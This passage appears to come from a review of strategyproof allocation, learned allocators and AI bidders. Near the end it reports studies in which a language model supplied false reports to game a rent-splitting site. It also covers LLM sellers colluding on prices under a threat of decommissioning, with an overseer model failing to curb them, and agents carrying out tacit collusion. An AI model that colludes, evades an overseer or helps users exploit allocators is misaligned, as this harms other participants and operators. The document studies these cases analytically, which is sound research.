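An operator might decide that strategyproofness isn't worth its drawbacks and believe what users report. Salamat and colleagues simulated that choice for a planner who visits three recipients in turn with a limited stock and wants to meet a similar fraction of each one's need. They tried 1,440 combinations of supply, need and the penalty for surplus stock. The damage from believing strategic reports was greatest at middling levels of supply, averaging 36.4% when the stock covered 40% of expected need and 34.0% when it covered 60%. When stock is very scarce, the planner gives little to anyone, however much they claim. When it is plentiful, recipients get what they need and have no reason to lie. In between, recipients can gain a lot by overstating their need.

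They also show that every strategyproof rule for this setting amounts to a menu. The planner decides which amounts are available, and each recipient gets the one it likes best. The simplest menu is a cap, under which everyone gets what it asks for up to a limit. A menu with a gap can do better if surplus stock is a burden to the recipient. Suppose hospitals can have any amount up to 10 units, or exactly 16, and each surplus unit lowers a hospital's utility by half a unit. A hospital that needs 11 takes 10, because 16 would leave it with five surplus units, while one that needs 13 takes 16. The prospect of surplus deters hospitals with modest needs from exaggerating them, but the surplus also uses up stock that later recipients could have had.

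Such rules recovered only part of the loss. Where surplus stock was cheap to hold, the best of them did better than believing the reports, by an average of 12% when needs were fairly predictable and 8% when they varied widely.

### Guarantees that hold whatever others do

Under a strategyproof mechanism, a user does best by reporting truthfully, but it may care more about how badly it could do if everyone else acted against it. Some credit schemes limit that damage without being strategyproof. Their guarantees are relative to a user's ideal utility, which is what it would get by picking its favourite rounds without competition, up to its fair share of rounds.

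Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (2021), prove that a user can secure half of its ideal utility in a simple auction with credits. Each user starts with credits in proportion to its fair share, and in each round the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose ten research groups share a telescope for 1,000 nights, and each has 100 credits. A group's ideal is the best 100 nights for its own work. It bids 2 credits on each of those nights and nothing on the others.

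The other nine groups have 900 credits between them, so they can outbid it on at most 450 nights. They don't know which nights it wants, so on average they block at most 45 of the 100 it wants. It could win the other 55, but its credits cover only 50. It therefore gets about half of its ideal, even if all nine rivals collude to keep it out.

Some uses take more than one round, such as an experiment that needs the telescope for five nights running. If one request can cover several rounds, a rival could reserve the telescope for weeks with a single low bid. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos, in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023), solve this by setting a minimum bid per round for such requests. With the right minimum, each user can again secure half of its ideal utility. They also prove that no rule can guarantee every user more than half in this setting.

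The proofs assume that a user's good rounds are random and that rivals can't predict them. That may be true of telescopes, where each group studies different objects, but not of a cluster before a conference deadline or an airport on the Friday before Christmas, when everyone wants the same hours. If the nine groups knew which 100 nights the tenth wanted, they could outbid it on all of them for little more than 200 of their 900 credits. The operator also has to tie each budget to a real user, since anyone with a second account would start with twice the credits.

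## Learned allocators: simulations of manipulation and guarantees built into the model

Bidders can exploit a learned allocator in two ways, and nobody can check it for loopholes by reading its weights. After training, a bidder can look for false reports that the fixed network happens to reward. If the allocator keeps adjusting to the requests it receives, a bidder can also use its current report to change later decisions. The evidence on both comes from simulations and proofs, not from allocators in use.

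### Lies that a trained network rewards

Dehghan and colleagues trained several networks to accept or refuse tasks as they arrived. One network could respond to a task's reported value, duration and resource demand in any way. They froze it at several points during training and tested it with false reports that combined 21 evenly spaced values with different durations or demands. At the worst point, a false report would have been advantageous in 43% of the situations they checked. Another network could never refuse a task because its reported value had risen, but its responses to duration and demand were not restricted in this way. At its worst point, a false report would have been advantageous in 29% of situations.

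By the end of training, the same search found no profitable way to lie to either network. The unrestricted network had learned to accept every task that fit and charge nothing, which left no reason to lie, but on the study's main task it achieved no more welfare than first come, first served. The search tried only a grid of reports, so it could have missed profitable lies between the grid points.

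### Moving the internal price

An allocator that updates as it goes often sets an internal price for each limited resource, such as staff hours or energy. In each round, it subtracts the price of the resources a bidder would use from the value the bidder reports, then serves the bidder with the highest result, called the adjusted report. A resource's price rises when its use runs ahead of the budget and falls when its use lags behind.

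Suppose districts A and B share a mobile clinic. Each district's visits use its own nurses, who can work in half of the rounds. Each district has an internal price that starts at 0.20, rises by 0.10 after the district gets a visit, and falls by 0.10 after a round without one. The winner pays its own internal price plus the other district's adjusted report. A values a visit at 0.55 in the first round and 0.80 in the second, while B values a visit at 0.50 in the first and 0.90 in the second.

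| | First round | Prices afterwards | Second round | A's total gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A wins, pays 0.50 | A 0.30, B 0.10 | B wins | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| A reports 0.40 in the first round | B wins | A 0.10, B 0.30 | A wins, pays 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.30 |

The payment prevents A from gaining within the first round by lying. But by letting B win that round, A makes itself cheap and B expensive in the second, and takes a visit that is worth more to B than to A.

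*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* proposes three changes to prevent this:

1. The winner pays as in the example, which removes the gain from lying in the current round.
2. The allocator freezes its internal prices for a block of rounds and updates them only between blocks, so a lie takes longer to pay off.
3. In about one round per block, the allocator offers the capacity to a random bidder at a random price and sells if the bidder's report is at least that high. A bidder that overstates its value may have to pay more than the capacity is worth to it, and one that understates it may miss a bargain.

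The simulated bidders used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. They played a 1,000-round game 1,000 times. The table shows welfare as a share of the maximum achievable with full knowledge of the future, for the better of two standard methods and for the simpler version of the remedy.

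| Setting | Standard method | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Five bidders, five shared limits | 67.8% | 85.0% |
| Bidders available only at random times | 59.0% | 85.5% |
| One bidder uses one limit, the others share a second | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| More valuable requests use more resources | 53.0% | 81.3% |
| Up to three units in each round | 69.8% | 88.9% |

The standard methods charge nothing, so the simulated bidders had an incentive to exaggerate, and the comparison mostly shows the benefit of payments. In the setting with two separate limits, payments alone gave welfare of 92.6%, compared with 90.7% for payments with frozen prices and 89.3% for all three changes. Freezing prices slows the allocator's response to demand, and the random offers sometimes give capacity to the wrong bidder or to nobody. With all three changes, reports tracked true values more closely than with payments alone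 (a rank correlation of 0.34 versus 0.30), but both figures are far below the 1 that truthful reports would give.

The remedy's proved bounds are more favourable, but they apply to long games. With *K* bidders and blocks of *L* rounds, a bidder whose report is wrong by *m* loses at least *m*²/(2*KL*) on average because of the random offers. The future benefit of that report is at most *γⁿ*/(1 − *γ*), where *n* is the number of rounds left in the block and *γ* is how much the bidder values a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. With five bidders, *γ* = 0.9 and blocks of 1,000 rounds, a report that is wrong by 0.1 can benefit the bidder only in about the last 153 rounds of a block. With blocks of 100 rounds, the bounds don't rule out a benefit in any round. For a game as short as the simulated one, the theorems' settings would give blocks of only 10 to 32 rounds.

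Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total welfare loss grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of rounds. A refined version, which predicts how each possible price would change demand, reduces this growth to √*T*. In a game 100 times as long, the simpler version would lose about 22 times as much welfare and the refined version 10 times as much, so the loss per round shrinks in both. No method can do substantially better than √*T*, even if every bidder is honest. Neither version ever exceeds the resource budgets.

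These bounds hold for one equilibrium in which bidders are nearly truthful, and the proof doesn't show that bidders would reach it. The proof assumes that each bidder's use of resources is public and that each bidder's values follow a fixed pattern. Its most doubtful assumption is that bidders are impatient. If *γ* is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the formulas rule out a lie of 0.1 only while at least 1,833 rounds remain in the block, so blocks of 1,000 rounds give no protection against it. An airline that plans its hub years ahead might be even more patient.

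### Penalising lies during training

Researchers have tried to make a fixed network strategyproof by penalising profitable lies during training, by checking the network afterwards, and by choosing a design in which such lies can't arise. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, started this work with RegretNet, a network that takes in all the bids and outputs each bidder's chance of winning each item and its payment. They call the most that a bidder could gain by lying, given the others' bids, its regret:

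*regret* = (utility from the best false report) − (utility from the truth)

An auction with zero average regret is strategyproof. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program draws a set of true values for the bidders.
2. For each bidder, it changes the bid in small steps that increase the bidder's utility, to find the most profitable lie.
3. It adjusts the network's weights to raise revenue and reduce regret, and increases the penalty on regret if it persists.

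RegretNet reproduced nearly all the optimal auctions that economists had worked out for several items, with very little regret. It also handled auctions with five bidders and ten items, for which nobody knew the optimum. For two bidders and three items, RegretNet took just over nine hours, while an older method that lists every possible bid and solves for the best rule directly took 69 hours with only five possible values for each item.

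But training never brings regret to zero, and it targets only average regret. If one bidder in 1,000 could gain 10 by lying and the rest could gain nothing, average regret would be 0.01. Dütting and colleagues prove that low regret on a large enough training sample implies low regret on new bidders drawn from the same distribution. An operator who trained a scheduler this way could therefore tell users that lying would gain them little on average, as long as demand resembled the training data. The operator couldn't promise this to a particular user, or to anyone in the week before a conference deadline, when the mix of jobs changes.

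### Checking a network after training

RegretNet's search for profitable lies can also miss the best one. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) replaced some of the network's smooth functions with ones made of straight segments, so that an integer program, an exact optimisation method, could represent the whole network. The program is guaranteed to find the most profitable lie for a given set of true values. In most of their tests, the usual search had found only about 60% to 80% of the true average regret. With one bidder and two items, for example, it found 0.014 instead of 0.019.

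The same networks earned between 0.568 and 0.593 in that auction, more than the 0.55 earned by the best strategyproof auction. They could beat it only because they weren't quite strategyproof, so comparing revenue overstates the performance of any network that leaves bidders a small incentive to lie.

Each certificate covers one set of values. For two bidders and three items, a certificate took an average of 161 seconds to compute, too slow for a scheduler that has to answer at once. A certificate computed for each request would also show only how much a truthful user with the reported values could have gained by lying, not whether the user had told the truth.

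Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, check all possible bids at once for single-item auctions. They only need to show that the network is monotone, meaning that a winning bidder still wins if it raises its bid while the others stay the same. A critical payment then makes bidding truthfully the best strategy. Their program searches for a counterexample, and if it finds one, they train the network further with a penalty on that case.

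If the fault persists, the program repairs the outcome after the bids arrive. It finds the highest bid at which the tentative winner would have lost, and the winner keeps the item only if their bid was higher. Otherwise nobody gets it. The repair guarantees truthful reporting whatever the network learned, but some sales are lost.

The check is practical only for tiny networks, here with two hidden layers of 20 units each. Guo and colleagues measured revenue against an upper bound that no strategyproof auction can reach. With two bidders, their method fell 0.26% short of that bound on average. A version of RegretNet that they had made exactly strategyproof with the same tools fell 2.7% short. With five bidders, the shortfalls were 0.87% and 2.8%, while a second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price fell only 2.4% short. The tests included bidding data from eBay, an electricity market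 and the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. However, the tests measured revenue, and an allocator of shared capacity is usually meant to maximize welfare.

Auctions of several items need a different fix. In *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024), the network offers each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that depends only on the other bidders' bids. Each bidder gets the option that is best for it according to its own bid, so it gains nothing by lying. Two bidders may still choose the same item, so after training, an optimisation program raises prices until no choices clash at a grid of possible values, with a margin large enough to rule out clashes between the grid points. In tests with up to eight bidders and ten items, GemNet earned slightly less revenue than RegretNet.

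For a deployed scheduler, these methods would replace an average with an exact guarantee. But the guarantee applies to only one set of weights, so the operator would have to repeat the check or repair after every retraining. The deployed software must also include the corrections made after bids arrive, because the network alone isn't strategyproof.

### A network that stays monotone

An operator could avoid repeated checks by using a network that is monotone whatever its weights, but Guo and colleagues argue against this design because it may rule out good allocation rules. They tested networks in which a bidder's priority must rise with its own bid and fall with everyone else's. These networks earned less than the second-price auction with a minimum price, and in one example no such rule can match the best auction.

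The network of Dehghan and colleagues is less restricted because it decides on one task at a time. It must not become less willing to accept a task if the reported value rises, or more willing if the reported duration or demand rises. It can respond in any way to the time and to which machines are busy. The design works as follows:

1. The network reverses the scales for duration and demand, so that a higher number always makes a task more attractive.
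2. It computes many weighted sums of the inputs. The weights on the reported quantities are always positive, so every sum rises when the task becomes more attractive.
3. It arranges the sums in groups, takes a smooth version of the maximum in each group, and then a smooth version of the minimum across groups. The maximum or minimum of rising quantities also rises.
4. A separate part adds an adjustment for the time and the busy machines, which the user's report can't affect.

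The output estimates how much more welfare the provider can expect from accepting the task than from refusing it. Training can change all the weights, but it can't make the output rise when a task's duration or demand increases.

No formula gives the lowest value that such a network accepts, so the program searches for it as the data-centre scheme for emergency power cuts does, by repeatedly halving a range of possible prices. It stops when the range is no wider than a millionth. The program tracks the rounding error in every calculation, which guarantees that the true threshold lies inside the range. It charges a price just above the top of the range and accepts the task if the reported value is at least that price. If it can't settle a calculation even at high precision, it returns an error.

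Small errors in the search could make a larger request cheaper than a smaller one. Suppose the exact thresholds are 5.000 for a two-hour task and 5.004 for a three-hour task, and the search is accurate only to 0.01. It might return 5.010 for the shorter task and 5.004 for the longer one, and the owner of the shorter task would save money by claiming three hours. The program therefore adds a correction that grows with the size of the request. Here it would raise the prices to 5.030 and 5.034, so the longer task would cost more.

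### Two pairs of resources

Dehghan and colleagues tested the network on a simulated provider with four resources. Valuable tasks, worth 24 each, need either resources 1 and 2 or resources 3 and 4. Low-value tasks, worth 6 each, need only resource 1 or only resource 4, but occupy it for twice as long. Accepting a low-value task on resource 1 may block a valuable one if resource 2 is free, but is sensible if resource 2 is busy, because no valuable task could then use resource 1.

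| | Low-value task on resource 1 | Low-value task on resource 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Resource 2 busy, resource 3 free | accept | refuse |
| Resource 2 free, resource 3 busy | refuse | accept |

A linear rule can't make all four decisions. It gives each task a score for its own features plus a score for which resources are busy, and the second score is the same for both tasks. The task on resource 1 would therefore need the higher feature score in the top row and the lower one in the bottom row.

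The benchmark was an upper bound on welfare, calculated with knowledge of all future arrivals. The new network reached 97.8% of it, compared with 93.8% for a linear learner based on earlier work by Stein and colleagues, and 89.0% for first come, first served. But the researchers built this task to defeat linear rules, and the results on four other simulated workloads were mixed. The table also includes a rule with one fixed price per unit of capacity and time, which they tuned on the same kind of simulated days they used to score it.

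| Workload | First come, first served | Fixed price | Linear learner | New network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of resources | 89.0% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| One resource, one valuable late task | 41.7% | 62.5% | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| One resource, many long tasks | 55.9% | 76.4% | 88.8% | 91.2% |
| Two resources, mixed demands | 77.0% | 82.1% | 79.2% | 81.2% |
| Two resources, some tasks need both | 74.1% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 95.3% |

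Other networks with built-in monotonicity did better than the new one on the third and fourth workloads. An operator would have to test several designs on its own workload, but could use the same pricing method for any monotone network.

On the paired task, training by trial and error took about six and a half hours, while training the network to copy the decisions of a hand-written rule took 261 seconds and reached 97.5%. The rule scored 97.3%, so on this task the network had little advantage over an engineer who had noticed the pairs. But the rule is easy to game. It accepts every task that needs two resources if both are free, so the owner of a refused task on resource 1 could claim to need resource 2 as well. The network that copies the rule doesn't have this loophole, because claiming resource 2 can't lower the price, and paying more than 6 would lose the owner money.

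### What a deployed scheduler would still need

The network stays strategyproof however much an operator retrains it, but only under the assumptions of the proof, including that owners can't lie about when a task arrives. In the paired task, the owner of a low-value task on resource 1 would benefit from waiting until resource 2 was busy. Dehghan and colleagues plan to address this by having the provider commit to decisions in advance.

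The proof also covers only one owner with one task, so it doesn't rule out collusion or false-name bidding. For example, a user might get a small task onto resource 2 under another name to make the main task on resource 1 cheaper. Owners must also know how long their tasks will take, and many cluster users don't.

All the tasks were synthetic, drawn from a few simple types with known frequencies. Real logs might contain users whose needs don't fit the model, such as a team that would accept half the machines for twice as long. The theorem about critical payments doesn't cover such a team because it has more than one acceptable outcome.

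The guarantee depends on payments, which can be large. On the paired task, the network charged users more than 94% of the welfare it created, while the linear learner charged about a third. Welfare doesn't count payments, so training did nothing to keep prices low. A university could return the money to its departments, but only by a formula that their reports can't influence. An allocator that charges nothing can't use this method. The FAA's SMART, for example, proposes routes and departure times but has no prices to deter false schedules.

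Retraining also brings back the problem of users shaping future decisions, because the proof assumes that each owner deals with the allocator only once. If an operator retrains the network on last month's requests, a research group that submits jobs every week can exaggerate now to influence next month's weights, even though no lie benefits it on the day. Retraining less often would delay the benefit, as frozen prices do, but a group that expects to use the cluster for years can wait.

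## AI bidders: experiments with learning algorithms and language models

Gaming an allocator has usually taken skill and patience, as it did for Mirage's users and JP Morgan's traders. An AI bidder can look for loopholes itself, and a language model can explain an allocator's weaknesses to anyone who asks. The evidence on the effects of these abilities comes from simulations, demonstrations and proofs. Hardly any of it concerns slots, spectrum, networks or computing time, and none of it shows an AI bidder gaming an allocator in real use.

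### Advice on misreporting

Spliddit is a website that divides rent, inheritances and credit for group projects, and thousands of people use it each year. For rent, each roommate states what every room is worth to them. The algorithm then assigns rooms and sets rents so that, according to these reports, nobody would prefer another roommate's room at that roommate's rent. If several divisions meet this condition, it picks the one that is best for the worst-off roommate. The algorithm isn't strategyproof, but its designers assumed this mattered little in practice because users don't know how it works.

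In *When AI Democratizes Exploitation*, Verma and Unnikrishnan (2025) argue that language models have removed this protection. They told Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 that they knew little about Spliddit, and asked how three of five roommates could keep the other two out of the three best rooms. In response to that one request, the model explained the algorithm and supplied false values to enter. They entered false reports for four scenarios on Spliddit's demonstration page, for an imaginary flat with a total rent of $36.

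The table shows each roommate's room and rent. The number in brackets is the room's honest value to that roommate minus the rent. The paper doesn't report this number, but it follows from the honest values the paper lists.

| Scenario | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | room 5, $4.20 (0.80) | room 4, $5.20 (0.80) | room 2, $9.20 (0.80) | room 1, $9.20 (0.80) | room 3, $8.20 (0.80) |
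| 1. A, B and C grab the best rooms | room 1, $9.20 (0.80) | room 2, $9.20 (−0.20) | room 3, $9.20 (−1.20) | room 4, $5.20 (0.80) | room 5, $3.20 (0.80) |
| 2. D and E fight back | room 4, $3.60 (1.40) | room 2, $9.60 (−0.60) | room 5, $3.60 (0.40) | room 1, $9.60 (0.40) | room 3, $9.60 (−0.60) |
| 3. The others subsidise E | room 2, $7 (1.00) | room 3, $7 (0) | room 5, $7 (−3.00) | room 4, $8 (−2.00) | room 1, $7 (3.00) |
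| 4. D and E try to cut their rent | room 3, $6 (2.00) | room 1, $8 (2.00) | room 2, $8 (2.00) | room 4, $7 (−1.00) | room 5, $7 (−3.00) |

In scenario 1, A, B and C each claim that a different one of the three best rooms is worth 15 to them and the other two are worth 1 or 2. They get those rooms, as the request to Claude specified, but B and C now pay more than their rooms are worth to them. D and E are exactly as well off as before because their worse rooms are cheap.

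In scenario 2, D and E claim that the rooms they want are worth 12. They recover the rooms they would have had if everyone had been honest, but each pays more, $9.60. Both would have done better to answer the coalition truthfully.

Scenario 3 raises E's gain by $2.20 but costs the four helpers $7.20 in total, so they could have saved $5 by paying E $2.20 directly. In scenario 4, D and E report almost the same value for every room. Verma and Unnikrishnan count the lower rents as a saving, but D and E also get the two worst rooms and end up worse off, while the three honest roommates each gain $1.20.

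The demonstration is good evidence that a language model can turn a plain request into reports that change an allocator's decision. But it offers little evidence that users would profit, because the coalitions in scenarios 1 and 4 lost money when judged by their own honest values. Verma and Unnikrishnan also entered every report themselves, used only one platform, and didn't compare the model's advice with what people could find without it.

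### Language models that bid for themselves

A model that places its own bids has to recognise when reporting truthfully is its best strategy. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models a private value and told them to maximise expected profit. They ran more than 1,000 auctions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, for under $400, and repeated the tests with four other models. They mainly wanted to know whether models could stand in for people in experiments, but the results also show how AI bidders behave.

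People usually bid above their value in sealed second-price auctions. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's small Llama-3-8B mostly bid below it, and only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to overbid as people do. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before bidding, bid almost exactly its value. A rising clock reduced errors for every model with enough data to compare, as it did for the people in Li's experiments. Even describing the sealed auction as a clock helped GPT-4o and Claude. The advantage of obviously strategyproof rules such as the clock auction therefore extends to simpler models, while a reasoning model may hardly need it. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

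Language models can also spot some rules that reward lying. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested them under rules that assign places from ranked lists. Under two strategyproof rules, the agents mostly ranked truthfully. The Boston mechanism first serves those who rank a place at the top, and under it the agents misreported more deliberately when they knew everyone's preferences and the number of places. Under an adjusted form of deferred acceptance, which has less obvious loopholes, their misreports often left them with a worse place. The researchers added this exploratory analysis after their preregistered tests.

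### Low bids without an agreement

US West and McLeod could communicate only through their bids, but learning programs may not need to communicate at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learning programs that competed for an item worth 1 to each of them. The programs could bid 19 amounts, from 0.05 to 0.95. After each auction, a program updated its estimate of the payoff from the bid it had just made. Each program bid at random in 2.5% of auctions at first, and this share then shrank towards zero. Each of the 1,000 runs lasted a million auctions.

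When the winner paid the second-highest bid, the programs settled on 0.95, the highest bid available. When the winner paid its own bid, the seller's average revenue was only 0.24. The programs had no memory of past auctions beyond their estimates, so they couldn't follow a strategy such as punishing a rival. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to a cycle like this one:

1. Both programs bid 0.30. Each wins half the auctions and earns 0.35 per auction on average.
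2. One program tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other earns nothing and starts to try other bids.
3. The second program also settles on 0.35. Each now earns 0.325 on average.
4. Both programs still have a higher estimate for 0.30, so they drift back to it.

In a second-price auction, a program pays no more for bidding higher and has no incentive to lower its bid towards its rival's, so the bids climb. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. Restricting the programs to small changes in their bids made little difference. When both programs started at 0.40, only the second-price auction recovered. When the programs were nudged towards low bids, revenue fell in both formats.

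In 500 simulations, first-price bids rose close to the competitive level when each bidder was told the lowest bid that would have won. With this information, a program could work out what every other bid would have earned. After its rival moved to 0.35, it would calculate that 0.30 now earned nothing, and its estimate for 0.30 would drop sharply. Google had started to give advertisers this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to first prices.

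The item was worth the same to both programs, so the low bids reduced the seller's revenue without reducing welfare. A public allocator may not mind the lost revenue, but when bidders' values differ, it also relies on bids to find the bidder with the highest value.

### How far the result depends on the settings

The most thorough critique is Rawat's *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023). Rawat varied ten or more factors at once, in hundreds of trials of up to 100,000 auctions each, and compared three kinds of bidding software: Q-learning; contextual bandits, which use information about the current auction to learn which bid pays best; and budget pacing, which adjusts bids so that an advertiser's budget lasts. Large advertising platforms mostly use budget pacing.

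| Bidding software | Format with higher revenue | Effect of more bidders on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | no clear difference | about 11% |
| Q-learning, values linked to rivals' information | second-price, slightly | about 12% |
| Contextual bandits | second-price | about 29% with one algorithm, less with the other |
| Budget pacing | first-price | about 18% and 27% |

The first row conflicts with Banchio and Skrzypacz's result, and the last reverses it. The number of bidders mattered more than the learning settings throughout, although budget size mattered most under pacing. An operator who chose an auction format because of the Q-learning results could therefore lose revenue if its bidders used pacing software. Rawat also avoids the word "collusion" for these results. A program that explores too little, one that saves its budget and one that punishes rivals can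 all produce the same low bids. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) likewise distinguishes high prices set by algorithms from the narrower case in which firms jointly sustain them.

Other work suggests that these results depend on particular settings. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) attributes the revenue loss in first-price auctions to specific versions of Q-learning in which all bidders use the same algorithm. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) found that collusion depends heavily on the programs sharing the same settings, and that a program that explores for longer than its rival earns more in the long run. According to the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning programs that explore enough don't collude, and there is little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set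 prices.

However, owners choose these settings and may choose ones that keep bids low. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) models two owners who each choose how much their program explores, knowing how it will perform in the long run. Each owner chooses more exploration than would be best for the two together, which weakens the collusion but never ends it.

Most allocators of shared capacity also run too few auctions for this kind of learning. An electricity market that clears every five minutes takes nine and a half years to hold a million auctions, and an airport coordinator allocates slots only twice a year. An owner could instead train a program in a simulated copy of the market, but the 2025 review describes a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market itself. Electricity markets are the most likely exception.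 Rawat cites a 2007 simulation by Tellidou and Bakirtzis in which learning bidders sustained tacit collusion even under competitive conditions.

### Language models that coordinate

Language models start with general knowledge of markets, so they can coordinate within a few rounds. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues set up a market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The sellers could message each other, and the prompt didn't suggest using the messages to collude.

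In some sessions, the sellers also read a message in which their chief executive threatened to decommission them if their profit margins were too low. In others, an overseer model read their messages and could restrict them, and the sellers were warned that they would lose their licences if they colluded. All the sellers in the table used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The last column is a rough estimate of the number of trades, out of a possible 150, calculated by dividing total profit by the average margin.

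| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

With messages, the sellers asked for more, and their asking prices moved closer together, but they sold less and earned less in total. Each missed trade also reduced welfare by $20, so the main damage came from unsold lots, as when a seller withholds supply. With ten sessions in each condition, the uncertainty ranges for the first two rows overlap. The effect of pressure is much clearer, and the overseer did not reduce it.

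In a separate comparison, the sellers' model also affected the price. GPT-4.1 sellers got an average of $91.44, while sellers using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised more with buyers and got $88.63.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports the closest test to an allocator of shared capacity. Two agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid over ten rounds for shares of a network link, which the Kelly mechanism divided in proportion to their payments. The whole link was worth 2 to the first agent. At the equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and gets half the link, so the first agent's profit is 0.5.

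In one run, the agents cut their bids to 0.1 and 0.2. The lower bidder's share fell to a third, but its profit rose to about 0.57 because it paid so little. It kept its bid at 0.1 and explained that each agent would earn 0.90 if its rival matched this. In three successive runs, the agents moved towards the outcome that maximised their joint profit.

Yao and colleagues call this outcome the social optimum, but they count only the bidders' profits. If all bidders cut their bids by the same proportion, their shares of the link and welfare stay the same, but the network operator receives less, in this case 0.2 instead of 1.

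The collusion also depended heavily on the prompt, which explained that all bidders would gain by cutting their bids together and advised the agent to signal with a low bid and punish a rival that exploited it. Agents that Yao and colleagues told to maximise their profit in the current round moved to the equilibrium. Agents with a longer horizon but no hint about cooperating changed their bids very slowly. The experiment therefore shows that language models can carry out a collusive plan without exchanging messages, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would think of one themselves.

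Cooperation also failed when the agents saw only the total of all bids. Feedback about rivals made Q-learning programs compete, because they could calculate what other bids would have earned, but it helped language models cooperate by letting them recognise and answer a rival's signal. An operator that doesn't know which kind of software its bidders use can't tell whether publishing bids will raise or lower prices.

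Few other tests resemble the allocation of shared capacity, apart from the simulations of Q-learning bidders in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025), a study of Canada's 3800 MHz auction, explains why spectrum auctions are so hard to simulate. With only ten licences, a bidder can ask for 1,024 different combinations in each round, which makes about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of bids over 20 rounds, before allowing for any response to rivals. Researchers therefore have to assume much of the bidders' behaviour in advance. Language models don't need to try every sequence, so they could make such tests more practical. Nobody appears to have published a test of AI bidders on airport slots or train paths.

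### Lying to one's own software

A company that uses bidding software has to tell it what the capacity is worth. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show that the company can sometimes do better by misreporting this value to its own software. They study programs that learn to do nearly as well as the best fixed bid would have done in hindsight. The shortfall from that bid is called regret, but it differs from the regret that RegretNet measures, which is the gain from lying. Their main example is the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which gives each bid a weight, chooses bids at random according to these weights, and raises the weights of bids that would have been profitable.

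Suppose two such programs meet in a long series of second-price auctions, one with a value of 1 and the other with a value of 0.5:

1. The stronger program soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time.
2. The weaker program now loses whatever it bids. No bid looks better than another, so its weights stop changing, and its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5.
3. The stronger program pays the weaker one's bid, which averages about 0.27 instead of 0.5.

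Now suppose the first owner's true value is 0.4. If it enters that value into its software, it loses nearly every auction to the rival, whose value is 0.5. If it enters 1 instead, it wins every time and pays about 0.27, gaining 0.13 per auction. Welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.4 per auction because the bidder with the lower value wins. No bidder could gain by lying in a single auction of this kind, but the owner gains over repeated auctions because its software's aggressive bidding changes what the rival's software learns.

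When learning programs bid for their owners, a second-price auction encourages owners to lie to their software, even though the auction is strategyproof. A first-price auction doesn't. If the programs' bids in a first-price auction settle into a stable pattern, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays about the second-highest value. The owners therefore face what amounts to a second-price auction, and each does best to tell its software the truth. The proof covers programs that seldom choose bids that have done badly.

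Lying can also cost the seller a lot. With two advertising slots, one worth half as much as the other, and two owners who value the slots equally and pay what they bid, the seller gets 33% of total welfare at equilibrium and 31% when the owners enter their true values into their software. When the owners enter whatever values benefit them most, one exaggerates as much as possible, the other understates somewhat, and the seller's share falls to 11%.

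Both owners can lose from this contest too. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) consider two firms whose software decides how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 0.5 to make.

| Costs the owners enter | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true (0.5) | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.028 |
| One enters 0.375 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.031 and 0.016 |
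| Both enter 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 |

An owner that understates its cost makes its own software produce more, and the rival's software responds by producing less. When both owners understate their costs, each earns 28% less than if both had been honest, and customers benefit from the lower price. This effect is the reverse of supply reduction, so lying to one's own software doesn't always harm the people an allocator serves.

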